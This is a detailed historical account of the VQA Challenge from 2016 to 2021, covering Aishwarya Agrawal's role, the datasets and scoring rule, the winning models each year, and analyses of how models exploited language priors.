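# Aishwarya Agrawal and the VQA Challenge, 2016–2021

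## 2015–2016: the dataset, the scoring rule and the first challenge

The VQA (visual question answering) Challenge was a competition in which computer systems answered free-form questions about images. A system received a photograph and a question such as "How many bikes are there?" and had to return a short answer, in this case a number. The challenge ran six times, from 2016 to 2021, and the organizers announced each year's results at a workshop of CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision.

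Aishwarya Agrawal helped create the dataset used in the competition while she was a doctoral student at Virginia Tech, working with Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh. She had earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at IIT Gandhinagar in 2014, according to Rising Stars' *Aishwarya Agrawal*, and she finished her doctorate at Georgia Tech in August 2019, according to Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal*. Many people contributed to the series. It won the Mark Everingham Prize in 2025, awarded to Agrawal, Yash Goyal, Ayush Shrivastava, Batra, Parikh and other contributors, and the VQA home page includes thanks to about thirty more people.

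### Why ask questions about pictures

In 2015 researchers mostly tested vision systems on classification. They trained a model on a fixed list of categories, such as dogs and cats, and checked whether it could sort new photographs into them. Agrawal explained her dissatisfaction with this in an interview with Scallan (2026), *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning*. A model tested that way can learn only the categories someone chose in advance, but a blind person who wants help from it would want to ask about anything, in ordinary language.

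Image captioning, in which a program writes a sentence describing a picture, was a popular alternative. In *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave two reasons against it. Captions are hard to grade, because people describe the same image in very different ways and do not agree on what a good caption should contain. They can also be too easy to produce without much understanding of the image. A simple program can find training photographs that resemble the test photograph, collect the captions people wrote for them, and reuse the one most similar to the others. Human judges rated 21.6% of these borrowed captions at least as good as captions people had written for the image itself. More elaborate systems reached only 27.3%.

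VQA questions ask for something specific, and most answers are a single word, so grading is easy. Zitnick and colleagues still warned that people might find solutions to the new task that "don't require 'true AI'", and they hoped to keep updating the dataset as parts of it became too easy.

### VQA v1.0

*VQA* (2015) describes how Agrawal, Jiasen Lu, Stanislaw Antol and colleagues built the dataset; the three named here contributed equally. The team began with 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in them. They added 50,000 cartoon scenes made from clip art so that researchers could work on reasoning without first having to solve object recognition in photographs. The full version 1.0 came out in October 2015.

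Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. In pilot studies, the team asked people for questions that would stump a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and people wrote the most varied and interesting ones for the robot. The final instructions described a robot that could already name objects, scenes, colors and facial expressions, and asked workers to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer from the picture. Three workers wrote one question each per image, and each could see the questions already asked.

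One of the questions workers wrote was "What is the mustache made of?" Answering it requires the picture, since common sense suggests hair and the worker presumably asked because the mustache is made of something else. The team told workers to write questions that required the image, but they did not always do so, which matters a good deal for the later history of the challenge.

Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase, and three more answered without seeing the image. There are 614,163 questions about the photographs and 150,000 about the cartoons, with about ten million answers in total. Zitnick and colleagues found that people who had only a caption answered 57% correctly, compared with 78% for people who saw the image, which is some evidence that the questions required more information than a caption contains.

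### VQA accuracy

Annotators often disagree without anyone being wrong. Some may write "white" where others write "tan" or "off-white". The scoring rule therefore gives credit according to how many of the annotators wrote the program's answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the evaluation code leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies this formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This is meant to keep machine scores consistent with human ones.

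If exactly one annotator gave the program's answer, nine of the ten subsets include that annotator and score 1/3, while the tenth scores 0, so the average is 0.3. With two matching annotators, eight subsets contain both and score 2/3, and the other two contain one and score 1/3, so the average is 0.6. With three, seven subsets score 1 and three score 2/3, so the average is 0.9. With four or more, every subset contains at least three matches, so the average is 1.

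So an answer can earn full credit even if most annotators wrote something else. If ten people split evenly between "yes" and "no", either answer scores 1. If all ten gave different answers, no answer can score more than 0.3.

Before comparing answers, the code puts them in lowercase, turns number words into digits and strips articles and most punctuation. It then counts only exact matches. Agrawal and colleagues considered less strict measures, such as the distance between words in Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. They rejected these measures for tending to group together words that must stay distinct in this task, such as "left" and "right". Exact matching seemed workable because 89.32% of answers were one word long.

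### Guarding the test set

Entrants had the answers for the training and validation images but not for the 81,434 test images, so they had to upload their predictions to a server to get a score. Withholding the answers does not by itself prevent overfitting. A team that uploads hundreds of variants of its system and keeps the best one is selecting partly for luck on those particular questions, and its score will overstate how well the system does on new questions.

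The organizers followed MS COCO in dividing the test photographs into four parts of roughly equal size. The VQA challenge page for 2016 sets out what each was for:

- Test-dev was for debugging and experiments, with up to ten uploads a day.
- Test-standard fed the public leaderboard and supplied the scores that papers were supposed to report.
- Test-challenge decided the winners, and entrants learned their scores on it only after the deadline.
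- Test-reserve stayed hidden. If a system did much better on test-standard than on test-reserve, the organizers would treat the gap as a red flag and investigate.

Teams could upload results for the full test set at most once a day and five times in all, and they were not allowed to open extra accounts to get around these limits. They could train on outside data but had to declare it.

The published scores give no sign that the winning system was overfitted to test-dev, the part of the test set where uploads were least restricted. It scored 66.67% on test-dev, 66.47% on test-standard and 66.9% on test-challenge. A system tuned to the quirks of test-dev should have scored clearly lower on the other two parts.

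### Four tracks and a winner

The 2016 challenge had four tracks, one for each combination of image type (photographs or cartoon scenes) and answer format (open-ended or multiple-choice). In the multiple-choice tracks, the program picked from 18 candidates. These included the most common correct answer, guesses from the people who had not seen the image, and the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset, with random answers filling the remaining places. Popular answers such as "yes" and "no" appeared on every list so that a program could not infer the type of question from the options.

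Interest was high enough to overload the evaluation servers. In late May, the organizers moved the deadline for all four tracks to June 5 (vqateam, 2016, *VQA Challenge Deadline Extended*).

University groups and companies in several countries submitted entries for open-ended questions about photographs. The organizers' results file, *real_open-ended_dev-challenge.json*, breaks down every score by answer type. These are the test-challenge scores for the top two teams and for three reference systems that the organizers entered.

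| System | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.88% | 70.97% | 0.36% | 1.21% |
| Nearest neighbor | 42.85% | 71.89% | 24.23% | 22.1% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 58.45% | 80.81% | 36.15% | 44.25% |
| Naver Labs (runner-up) | 64.89% | 83.78% | 37.67% | 54.74% |
| UC Berkeley and Sony (winner) | 66.9% | 83.79% | 38.9% | 58.64% |

The nearest-neighbor system searched the training set for similar questions, picked the one whose image most resembled the test image, and copied its most common answer. The best baseline was a fairly plain neural network. It separately turned the question and the image into lists of numbers, multiplied the two lists position by position, and chose among 1,000 frequent answers.

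A program that answers "yes" to everything gets 71% on the yes/no questions, partly because an answer earns full marks if at least four of the ten annotators gave it. Scores on these questions therefore start high and fall within a narrow range. The winner beat the baseline by only 3 points and Naver Labs by 0.01. All the systems were poor at counting. Nearly all of the progress came on the "other" questions, which covered colors, objects, places and activities. There the winner beat the baseline by more than 14 points and the runner-up by almost 4.

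### How the winning system worked

Fukui, Park and colleagues described the winning system in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016). The system addressed the narrow technical problem of how to combine what a network extracts from the image with what it extracts from the question.

Their network represented the image and the question each as a list of 2,048 numbers. The usual ways of merging such lists were to join them end to end, add them, or multiply them position by position, which pairs the first image feature with the first question feature, the second with the second, and so on. But which image features matter depends on the question. An image feature that tracks the presence of yellow, for example, matters for questions about color but hardly at all for questions about number, and the relevant question feature may not be at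 the same position in its list. The outer product multiplies every image feature by every question feature, which gives the network a separate number for each possible pair.

The outer product of two lists of 2,048 numbers has about 4.2 million entries. Connecting each entry to each of the system's 3,000 possible answers would take about 12.5 billion adjustable weights, far too many to train in practice.

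Multimodal compact bilinear pooling, or MCB, gets an approximation of the outer product without ever computing it. The method uses a technique called Count Sketch:

1. Make a new list of 16,000 slots, all zero. For each of the 2,048 positions in the image list, choose one of the slots at random and choose a random sign, plus or minus. These choices stay fixed from then on.
2. Add each image feature, with its sign, to its slot. Features that land in the same slot are summed, and the random signs keep such collisions from piling up in one direction.
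3. Do the same for the question list, with its own random choices.
4. Combine the two new lists by convolution, an operation that multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other and adds up the products in a regular pattern.

The method works because of a mathematical fact: convolving the two sketches gives exactly the sketch one would have got by computing the whole outer product and compressing that. Convolution is also cheap. A fast Fourier transform turns it into position-by-position multiplication, and a reverse transform recovers the result. With $x'$ and $q'$ for the compressed image and question lists, the output is

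$$\text{FFT}^{-1}\big(\text{FFT}(x') \odot \text{FFT}(q')\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Going from 16,000 slots to 3,000 answers takes 48 million weights instead of 12.5 billion.

The system used MCB twice. The first use was for attention, which gives more weight to the image regions most relevant to the answer. The network divided the image into a grid, combined each cell's features with the question through MCB, and used the result to compute a weight for the cell. It then added up the features of all the cells according to their weights, producing a single list of image features. The second MCB step combined this list with the question, and a final layer chose the answer.

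Fukui and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered. Without attention, the gain from MCB was modest, with a score of 59.83% on test-dev against 58.57% for position-by-position multiplication. To check whether MCB did better only because it had more weights, they also tested a network that joined the lists end to end, with extra layers to bring it to about 46 million weights. It scored 57.10%. Adding attention helped much more, but only in combination with MCB. It raised MCB's score to 62.50% but left the score of a network that joined the lists unchanged at 58.36%.

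Extra data and an ensemble also contributed to the winning margin. A single MCB model with attention, trained on both the training and validation images, reached 64.2% on test-dev. Adding about a million questions and answers from another dataset, Visual Genome, and word representations learned from outside text raised that to 65.4%. The team entered an ensemble of seven models, whose combined predictions reached 66.7%. The best single model was half a point ahead of Naver Labs on test-dev, so MCB with attention and extra data would probably have won narrowly without the ensemble.

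### Agrawal's analysis of the results

The 2016 challenge page lists Agrawal first among five organizers, ahead of Antol, Larry Zitnick, Batra and Parikh. At the workshop in Las Vegas on June 26 she gave the talk that introduced the challenge, announced the winners and analyzed the results, according to the VQA workshop program. The teams from Berkeley and Naver Labs spoke later that morning, as did Andrew Shin, Kuniaki Saito and colleagues, who had won on the cartoon scenes.

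Only about five points separated the top nine entries, and an average score does not show whether two systems with similar scores fail on the same questions or for the same reasons. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three models: the organizers' baseline, which had no attention; a model with attention by Lu, Jianwei Yang, Batra and Parikh, which had led the public leaderboard shortly before the deadline; and MCB. All three were trained on the training set alone. The MCB model, which scored 60.36% on the validation questions, used the winning design but was not the seven-model ensemble that had scored 66.9%.

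To test how the models handled unfamiliar inputs, they measured how far each validation question and its image were from the most similar training examples. A negative correlation between distance and accuracy would mean that a model did worse on less familiar inputs. The correlation was about −0.4 for the two other models. For MCB it was −0.14, which they did not count as significant, and they concluded that MCB generalized better to new combinations of question and image. That conclusion is a little shaky because they measured distance in each model's own internal representation, and the three scales may not be comparable.

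Unfamiliar *answers* were a problem for all three models. They measured how far the correct answer was from the answers to similar training examples, and this distance had a correlation with accuracy of −0.47 for MCB and −0.62 for the other two. In their example, from the baseline, the correct answer for a picture is "green cone". The training data contained green things and cones but no green cone, and the model failed to combine the two.

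They then fed the models only the beginning of each question. MCB had already reached its final answer after half the words for 45% of questions, and the other attention model had for 49%. On half-questions, MCB kept 67% of its full accuracy, or roughly 40% instead of 60%. Some of this is reasonable, since a question that begins "How many" has already narrowed the answers a good deal, but the object to be counted usually comes later.

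For the last test they took 263 questions, such as "How many zebras?", each asked about at least 25 validation images, and checked how often each model's answer changed with the image. MCB gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 40% of these questions, compared with 42% for the other attention model and 56% for the baseline, so attention seems to have helped.

A model that repeats an answer may still be right, since the correct answer may be the same for most of the pictures. On the questions where MCB repeated an answer for just over half of the images, its average accuracy was 73%, compared with 60.36% overall. For example, workers were looking at the picture when they wrote their questions, and they asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow on the ground. A model could answer "snow" every time, without using the image, and be right.

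Agrawal, Batra and Parikh described such models as "myopic", "stubborn" and prone to "jump to conclusions", but said they used these adjectives only as a teaching device and were not claiming that the models resembled people. They also pointed out that the behavior was in some sense correct, because training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its data, and these models had done so. They left open whether the field needed new kinds of models or a dataset with different biases. The organizers changed the dataset for the 2017 challenge.

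## 2017–2018: a rebalanced dataset and tests for guessing

Yash Goyal, Tejas Khot, Douglas Summers-Stay, Batra and Parikh built the new dataset, VQA v2.0, to make guessing from the question less effective. They described it in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). Agrawal, whom they thanked for discussions, co-authored the longer journal version by Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2018).

Guessing had worked well on v1.0. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Workers mostly asked about things they could see, so a program could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, and score 87% on them.

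### Complementary images

Goyal and colleagues kept the old questions and looked for a second image to go with each. They used a neural network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and showed these to a worker along with the question and its answer. The worker had to pick a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?", for instance, only makes sense for a photograph with a woman in it. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new image.

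In one of the resulting pairs, the answer to "Who is wearing glasses?" is "man" for one image and "woman" for the other. A model that ignores the image has the same input both times, so it must give the same answer and get one wrong.

The team balanced the dataset question by question because evening out the answers across the whole dataset could still have left each type of question easy to guess. In v1.0, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to those beginning "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. Opposite biases like these can cancel out in the overall count of "yes" and "no" answers.

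The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24, often because the object was small or the alternative answer was rare (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow). In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original. A model trained on questions alone still scored 44.26% on v2.0.

### The 2017 challenge

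The organizers dropped the cartoon scenes and the multiple-choice format, leaving a single track for open-ended questions about photographs. They also moved the competition from CodaLab, which hosted it in 2016, to EvalAI, an open-source platform for AI competitions. According to the rules (VQA, 2017), EvalAI could score a full set of test answers in about three minutes. The organizers kept the upload limits and the four-way split of the test set.

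VQA's 2017 workshop page lists Agrawal first among the organizers. She and Goyal shared a session in Honolulu on July 26, where they presented the dataset, the winners and an analysis of the results.

Scores from 2016 and 2017 are not comparable, because the questions were different. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect with MCB, the design that had won in 2016:

| Training data | Test data | Overall | Yes/no |
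|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | v1.0 | 60.36% | 81.20% |
| v1.0 | v2.0 | 54.22% | 70.40% |
| Half of v2.0 | v2.0 | 56.08% | 74.89% |
| All of v2.0 | v2.0 | 59.14% | 77.37% |

These are scores on the validation questions. The unchanged model scored 6 points lower overall on the new questions, and almost 11 points lower on yes/no questions. Training on v2.0 recovered most of the loss, partly because v2.0 has more training data.

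MCB, the 2016 winner, scored 62.27% on the test-standard part of v2.0 after training on both the training and validation questions. That fits the progress chart in the 2018 workshop slides by Batra, Parikh and colleagues, which shows the 2017 winner 6.7 points above the 2016 winner and the 2018 winner another 3.4 points higher. Subtracting those gains from the 2018 winner's 72.41% gives about 69% for 2017 and 62.3% for 2016.

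The first of these gains probably overstates how much the models improved. The 2016 winner was an ensemble of seven networks, but the MCB model that Goyal and colleagues retrained seems to have been a single network, since it has the same v1.0 validation score as the single network in Agrawal's 2016 analysis. The 2017 winner was an ensemble of 30 networks. One of them scored 65.67% on test-standard by itself, 3.4 points above MCB, or about half of the official gain.

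### The 2017 winner: objects, soft targets and tuning

Damien Teney of the University of Adelaide and Peter Anderson of the Australian National University led the winning team, according to the Australian Centre for Visual Technologies' *We're number one in VQA 2.0* (2017). The other members came from Adelaide, Microsoft and Stanford. Teney, Anderson and colleagues called their model relatively simple in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017). It represented the image and the question as two lists of numbers and multiplied them position by position, the plain method MCB had beaten the year before.

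The biggest improvement came from the image features. The grid cells that earlier attention models used can cut an object in half or lump several together. The 2017 team used a method from *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), by Anderson and others. An object detector, trained on labeled objects and attributes from Visual Genome, picks out up to 100 regions that contain something recognizable, such as a helmet or a foot. This step is "bottom-up" because it doesn't depend on the question. The network then applies attention to these regions instead of grid cells. On the validation questions, a single network scored 63.15% with these regions and 59.35% with a 7-by-7 grid.

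The team also changed what the network learned to predict. The usual approach treated one answer as correct and all the others as wrong. Teney and colleagues had the network give each of 3,129 candidate answers its own score between 0 and 1, and trained it to match the credit that the answer would earn under the challenge's rule. If seven annotators wrote "white", two "tan" and one "beige", the targets are 1, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss for one question, which training tries to minimize, is

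$$L = -\sum_j \big[s_j \log \hat{s}_j + (1 - s_j)\log(1 - \hat{s}_j)\big]$$

where $s_j$ is the target for answer $j$ and $\hat{s}_j$ is the network's score. Each term is smallest when the score equals the target, so the network learns to estimate how many points each answer is worth. Going back to a single correct answer lowered accuracy to 60.47%.

The rest was tuning, and the experiments took more than 3,000 GPU-hours. Most choices had a small effect. Smaller batches of training questions lowered the score by 0.8 points, learning word representations from scratch by 0.9, and a more common type of activation function by 1.5. When the team removed its improvements one after another, the score fell to 52.52%. In the slides for its talk, *A Simple VQA Model with a Few Tricks and Image Features*, the team summed up the method with a mock formula in which performance is roughly the number of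 ideas times the number of GPUs, divided by training time.

Combining 30 copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, raised the test-standard score from 65.67% to 70.34%. The combined score is higher than the 69% implied by the organizers' chart, perhaps because the team kept improving its system after the deadline.

Teney and colleagues also found that a single network earned full marks on both images of a complementary pair only about 35% of the time. They considered this a better indication of the state of the field than their headline score. The network did almost as well when it ignored the question's word order (62.53% against 63.15%), so either most questions can be answered from their keywords or the network was making little use of grammar.

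### The 2018 winner: Pythia

The 2018 challenge used v2.0 again. Meta Research announced in *Facebook Research at CVPR 2018* (2018) that a team from Facebook AI Research had won. Batra and Parikh were on the winning team and also helped run the workshop, where Parikh gave the welcome and Batra the closing remarks.

In *Pythia v0.1*, Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues (2018) improved the 2017 winner's design in steps. The scores below are for a single model on test-dev, and each row includes the changes above it.

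| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2017 winner's design | 65.32% |
| Larger layers, simpler activation functions and other changes to the network | 66.91% |
| Higher learning rate, reached gradually | 68.05% |
| Newer object detector, adjusted during training | 68.49% |
| More training data | 69.24% |
| Grid features added to object features | 69.81% |
| 100 regions for every image | 70.01% |

Together, the changes raised the model's score on test-standard from 65.67% to 70.24%, although the last two came after the challenge deadline. The extra training data included mirror images of the photographs, for which the team swapped "left" and "right" in the questions and answers.

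None of these steps involved a new idea about how to answer questions. For example, the team changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Raising it all at once made training fail, so they increased it fivefold over the first thousand steps and cut it again later. This change added 1.1 points, more than the new object detector did.

An ensemble of copies of the best model leveled off at 70.96% on test-dev. The team reached 72.18% with an ensemble of 30 models trained on different data and with different object detectors. Averaging removes errors only where the models disagree, and copies of one design tend to fail on the same questions.

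The winning entry scored 72.41% on test-challenge. Two teams shared second place, one led from Hangzhou Dianzi University with 71.91% and one from Seoul National University with 71.69%. On test-standard, the winning entry scored 72.25%, only 1.9 points above the best score Teney and colleagues had published the previous August. Some of the year's official gain of 3.4 points had therefore come within weeks of the 2017 challenge.

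### Where the 2018 systems failed

Forty teams took part in 2018. The program from VQA (2018) lists only Goyal as the speaker for the results session, but the slides list both Goyal and Agrawal as authors. The slides contain a much more detailed analysis than the ranking.

For 82.5% of the questions, at least one of the ten best systems answered correctly. That is 10 points above the winner's own score, so the systems had somewhat different strengths. Some of the gap is luck, since whenever two systems disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is usually right. Many of the questions that all ten got wrong had rare answers and began with phrases such as "What is written on the", "What is the name of", "What time is it" and "Why is the". A system that chooses from about 3,000 frequent answers, as the 2017 winner did, cannot give the name on a shop sign unless that name is on its list.

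Goyal and Agrawal then ran three tests for guessing. The first measured accuracy on complementary images, where the 2017 winner had scored 52.7%. The second left out questions whose answer was the most common one in training for that type of question, and then those with either of the two most common answers. The third used questions that combined familiar concepts in a new way, meaning that the concepts had appeared in training but the particular question and answer had not appeared together. The gaps in this table are for the leading systems, except the one for complementary images, which is the difference between the best score on that test and the best overall score.

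| Questions | Gap below overall score in 2018 | Gain in best score since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 3.4 points |
| Complementary images | about 15 points | 4.8 points |
| Most common answer excluded | 5–6 points | 3.8 points |
| Two most common answers excluded | 15–16 points | 3.3 points |
| New combinations | 12–13 points | 3.4 points |

Much of the drop of 15–16 points probably comes from removing easy questions, so it is weaker evidence of guessing than it appears. For questions beginning "Is the" or "Does the", the two most common answers are "yes" and "no", so this test removes nearly all the yes/no questions, which are the easiest for systems. Judging by the scores by answer type that Teney and colleagues published, leaving out yes/no questions would by itself have lowered the 2017 winner's score from 70.3% to about 59%. The smaller drop of 5–6 points is less affected, because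 removing only the most common answer leaves many yes/no questions in.

From 2017 to 2018, systems improved at about the same rate on all the tests, and they were no less dependent on familiar answers than before. The best score on new combinations rose by exactly as much as the best overall score, and the best score with the two most common answers excluded rose by slightly less. Only the best score on complementary images rose by clearly more, and systems also had more errors left to fix there. The best system in 2018 made about 11% fewer errors overall than the best in 2017, about 10% fewer on complementary images and about 8% fewer on new combinations.

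An even harsher measure computes accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averages those accuracies, so a rare answer counts as much as "yes". The scale on Goyal and Agrawal's chart of these results ends at 30%.

### VQA-CP

The exclusion test came from Agrawal's earlier work on language priors. Complementary images weakened language priors, but the training and test questions in v2.0 still had similar distributions of answers, so any priors a model learned in training would still help it on the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data so that those priors would hurt performance. They made a new version of each of the two VQA datasets and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

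Agrawal and her colleagues merged the training and validation questions, leaving out the test questions because their answers were secret. They grouped the questions by their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" went into the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the dog question with the answer "black" went into another group. They then put each whole group into either the new training set or the new test set. In the version made from v1.0, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They assigned the groups so that few words in the test set would be missing from training. In the v2.0 version, 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also appear in training.

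Agrawal and her colleagues reasoned that a model that really recognizes colors should be able to recognize black at test time even if most of the objects it was asked about in training were white. MCB scored 59.71% on the ordinary v2.0 validation questions and 36.33% on VQA-CP. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than random guessing. Accuracy also fell sharply for all the other models they tested.

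Some of that drop comes from the severity of the test. The change would not affect a model that had learned no priors, but it would systematically mislead one that relies on them a little when the image is unclear. This reliance is hard to call a defect, because an answer's past frequency is useful evidence in most settings. MCB's score on "other" questions, which have many possible answers, fell by a more moderate 11 points, from 51.76% to 40.57%.

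Agrawal and colleagues also proposed GVQA, a model designed to resist priors. One part recognizes what is in the relevant region of the image, without access to the opening words of the question. Another part uses the whole question to predict the kind of answer needed, such as a color. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP, compared with 24.96% for the attention model it was based on, but on ordinary v2.0 questions it scored 48.24%, below that model's 52.02%.

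Many researchers went on to design methods for VQA-CP, and scores rose. Teney, Kushal Kafle, Christopher Kanan and others argued in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that much of this progress was spurious. Because each group of questions was placed entirely in either the training set or the test set, an answer that was common in training was usually rare in the test, and vice versa. A method could therefore score well by learning the training priors and favoring answers that were rare in training.

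They demonstrated this with a program that used only the question's opening words, not the image. It counted how often each answer followed those words in training, then guessed at random, favoring answers that had been *less* common. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, higher than any published method in their comparison. It got almost none of the "other" questions right, but its overall score of 31.81% was slightly above GVQA's.

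Two habits had made the problem hard to notice. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favors methods that go against the training priors, even unintentionally. They also usually checked performance on ordinary questions by retraining the model on v2.0, where answers are more balanced and the priors are weaker. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested the same trained model on both those questions and the test set. When they blocked an ordinary network's first choice of answer, its score on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the test set but fell from 79% to 44% on the held-out questions.

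This objection counts much more against the later methods than against Agrawal's original finding, because MCB and the other models she tested had not been designed or tuned for VQA-CP. Teney and colleagues themselves still considered the dataset useful. They recommended that researchers report results on held-out training questions as well as on the test set, and focus on the "other" questions, where guessing against the priors gains very little.

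## 2019–2021: more tasks, large ensembles and pretrained models

In the challenge's last three editions, from 2019 to 2021, the main track kept the VQA v2.0 questions, and the organizers added tracks with other datasets. One of these, TextVQA, ran in all three years and used only questions that require reading text in the image. It addressed a weakness found in the 2018 analysis, where all ten leading systems had failed on many questions beginning "What is written on the".

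### The added tracks

GQA ran in 2019. Its 20 million pairs of images and questions test multi-step reasoning, such as finding the object to the left of a lamp and then naming its color. According to VQA's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop* (2019), each question comes with a structured representation of its meaning, and the dataset has measures besides accuracy, including one for whether a system's answers are consistent with each other.

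TextCaps (2020 and 2021) required captions that use the text in an image, such as the brand name on a bottle. VizWiz (2020) used photographs that blind people had taken to learn about their surroundings, along with their recorded spoken questions.

In Visual Dialog, a system answers a series of questions about one image. A follow-up such as "Is it open?" depends on the earlier questions and answers, so the system also has to keep track of the conversation. The workshop added the subject to its scope in 2018, and the first Visual Dialog Challenge took place later that year at ECCV, another computer vision conference. The CVPR workshop hosted the second and third editions in 2019 and 2020, but had no Visual Dialog track in 2021.

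These are the winners of the added tracks, by team name or affiliation:

| Track | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Kakao Brain | – | – |
| TextVQA | DCD_ZJU | NWPU_Adelaide_Team | Mia |
| TextCaps | – | colab_buaa | Microsoft and University of Rochester |
| VizWiz | – | Runze Zhang and colleagues | – |
| Visual Dialog | MReaL-BDAI | Technion | – |

Systems were much further from human performance on GQA than on VQA v2.0. People answer 89.3% of GQA questions correctly. The best system compared in *MoVie* (Nguyen, Goswami and Chen, 2020) scored 63.2%, even though its developers had also trained it on detailed labels of the objects in each image and their relations. It was 12 points behind people on questions with two possible answers and 38 points behind on open ones.

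VizWiz was also hard. *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, Misra and colleagues, 2020) reports that Pythia, the main track's 2018 winner, scored 68.31% on VQA v2.0 and 54.22% on VizWiz. It attributes the difficulty to poor image quality, conversational phrasing and questions that the photograph cannot answer.

### 2019: comparing every word and region

A team from Hangzhou Dianzi University won the main track in 2019, after leading one of the two entries that tied for second place in 2018. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) described the team's model, MCAN, in *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering*. Earlier attention models mostly used the question to pick out relevant parts of the image. MCAN also compares the question's words with each other and the image's regions with each other.

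It does this with an operation from the Transformer, a network design that researchers first developed for machine translation. For each word or region, the network computes a query $q$, a list of $d$ numbers that stands for what to look for. It compares the query with a key for every item in a group, and uses the results to weight the items' values:

$$\text{attention}(q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

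The rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values. The product $qK^T$ gives one number per item, which is high if the item's key matches the query. The softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same group, either the words or the regions. In guided attention, the queries come from the regions and the keys and values from the words, so each region's representation takes in information from the words most relevant to it. MCAN first passes the question through six layers of self-attention. It then passes the regions through six layers, each of which applies self-attention among the regions and then guided attention using the output of the last question layer.

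Yu and colleagues illustrated this with a question about the number of sheep in a picture. In the last layer, the attention among words concentrated on "sheep", and the attention among the 20 detected regions concentrated on the three related to the answer. Attention among regions helps with counting because an object detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one animal, and a model has to work out which boxes show the same animal. In the six-layer model, self-attention among regions raised accuracy on number questions by 4.5 points on the validation set.

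Adding layers raised the overall score more than adding self-attention did. A model with one full layer scored 65.4% and one with six scored 67.2%, while adding both kinds of self-attention to a one-layer model raised the score by 0.6 points.

A single MCAN model scored 70.90% on test-standard. The 2017 winner's single model had scored 65.67% with the same kind of image features, so better ways of relating the question to the image, along with changes in training, added about 5 points in two years. An ensemble of four MCAN models reached 72.45%, slightly more than the 2018 winner's ensemble of 30.

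The winning entry combined 27 models and scored 75.23% on test-standard and 75.26% on test-challenge. Adding 23 more copies of the same model to an ensemble of four probably would not have raised the score by almost 3 points, since an ensemble of Pythia copies had leveled off less than a point above a single copy. So the final entry probably also had better or more varied image features.

### 2020: back to the grid

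The winning team in 2020, MoVie+GridFeat, came mainly from Facebook AI Research. It started from MCAN, replaced the detected objects with a grid, and added a module for counting.

The first change reversed what had seemed to be the main lesson of 2017, that detected regions work better than a grid. Most later systems had used regions, but Jiang and colleagues suspected that the regions themselves were not the reason for the improvement. They took the same kind of detector, trained on the objects and attributes in Visual Genome, and skipped the step that cuts out regions. Instead, they read off the features at every position of a regular grid. These are the results with the same answering model, on part of the validation set:

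| Image features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grid from a network trained to classify images | 60.76% |
| Regions from the detector | 64.29% |
| Grid from the same detector | 63.64% |
| Grid from a detector retrained with one feature list per region | 64.37% |

The retraining forced each grid position to carry all the information about its part of the image. This made the detector worse at finding objects but the grid slightly better for answering questions.

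The gap between the grids in the first and last rows came from differences in training and image size. At the same image size, training on Visual Genome instead of ordinary classification added about 2.5 points, and larger input images added another 1.1. Regions had succeeded in 2017 largely because they came with better training data and sharper images. Jiang and colleagues also found that their system answered a question in 18 milliseconds with the grid and 889 with regions, because finding and processing the regions took up 98% of the time.

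MCAN's test-dev score rose from 70.93% to 72.01% with region features from a stronger image network, and to 72.59% with grid features from the same type of network. Most of the separately measured improvement in 2020 therefore came from the image features.

The counting module, MoVie, adjusts the image features at every position on the grid according to the question. If $v$ is the list of features at one position, the module replaces it with

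$$\bar{v} = v + W^T(v \otimes \Delta\gamma)$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplication position by position, $\Delta\gamma$ is a list of numbers that the network computes from the question, and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. For a question about sheep, $\Delta\gamma$ can strengthen the features that indicate sheep wherever they occur. The module does this four times and only then averages over the grid. Nguyen and colleagues argued that this suits counting, which requires a search of the whole image, better than the usual approach of first summarizing the image in one list and then combining that list with the question.

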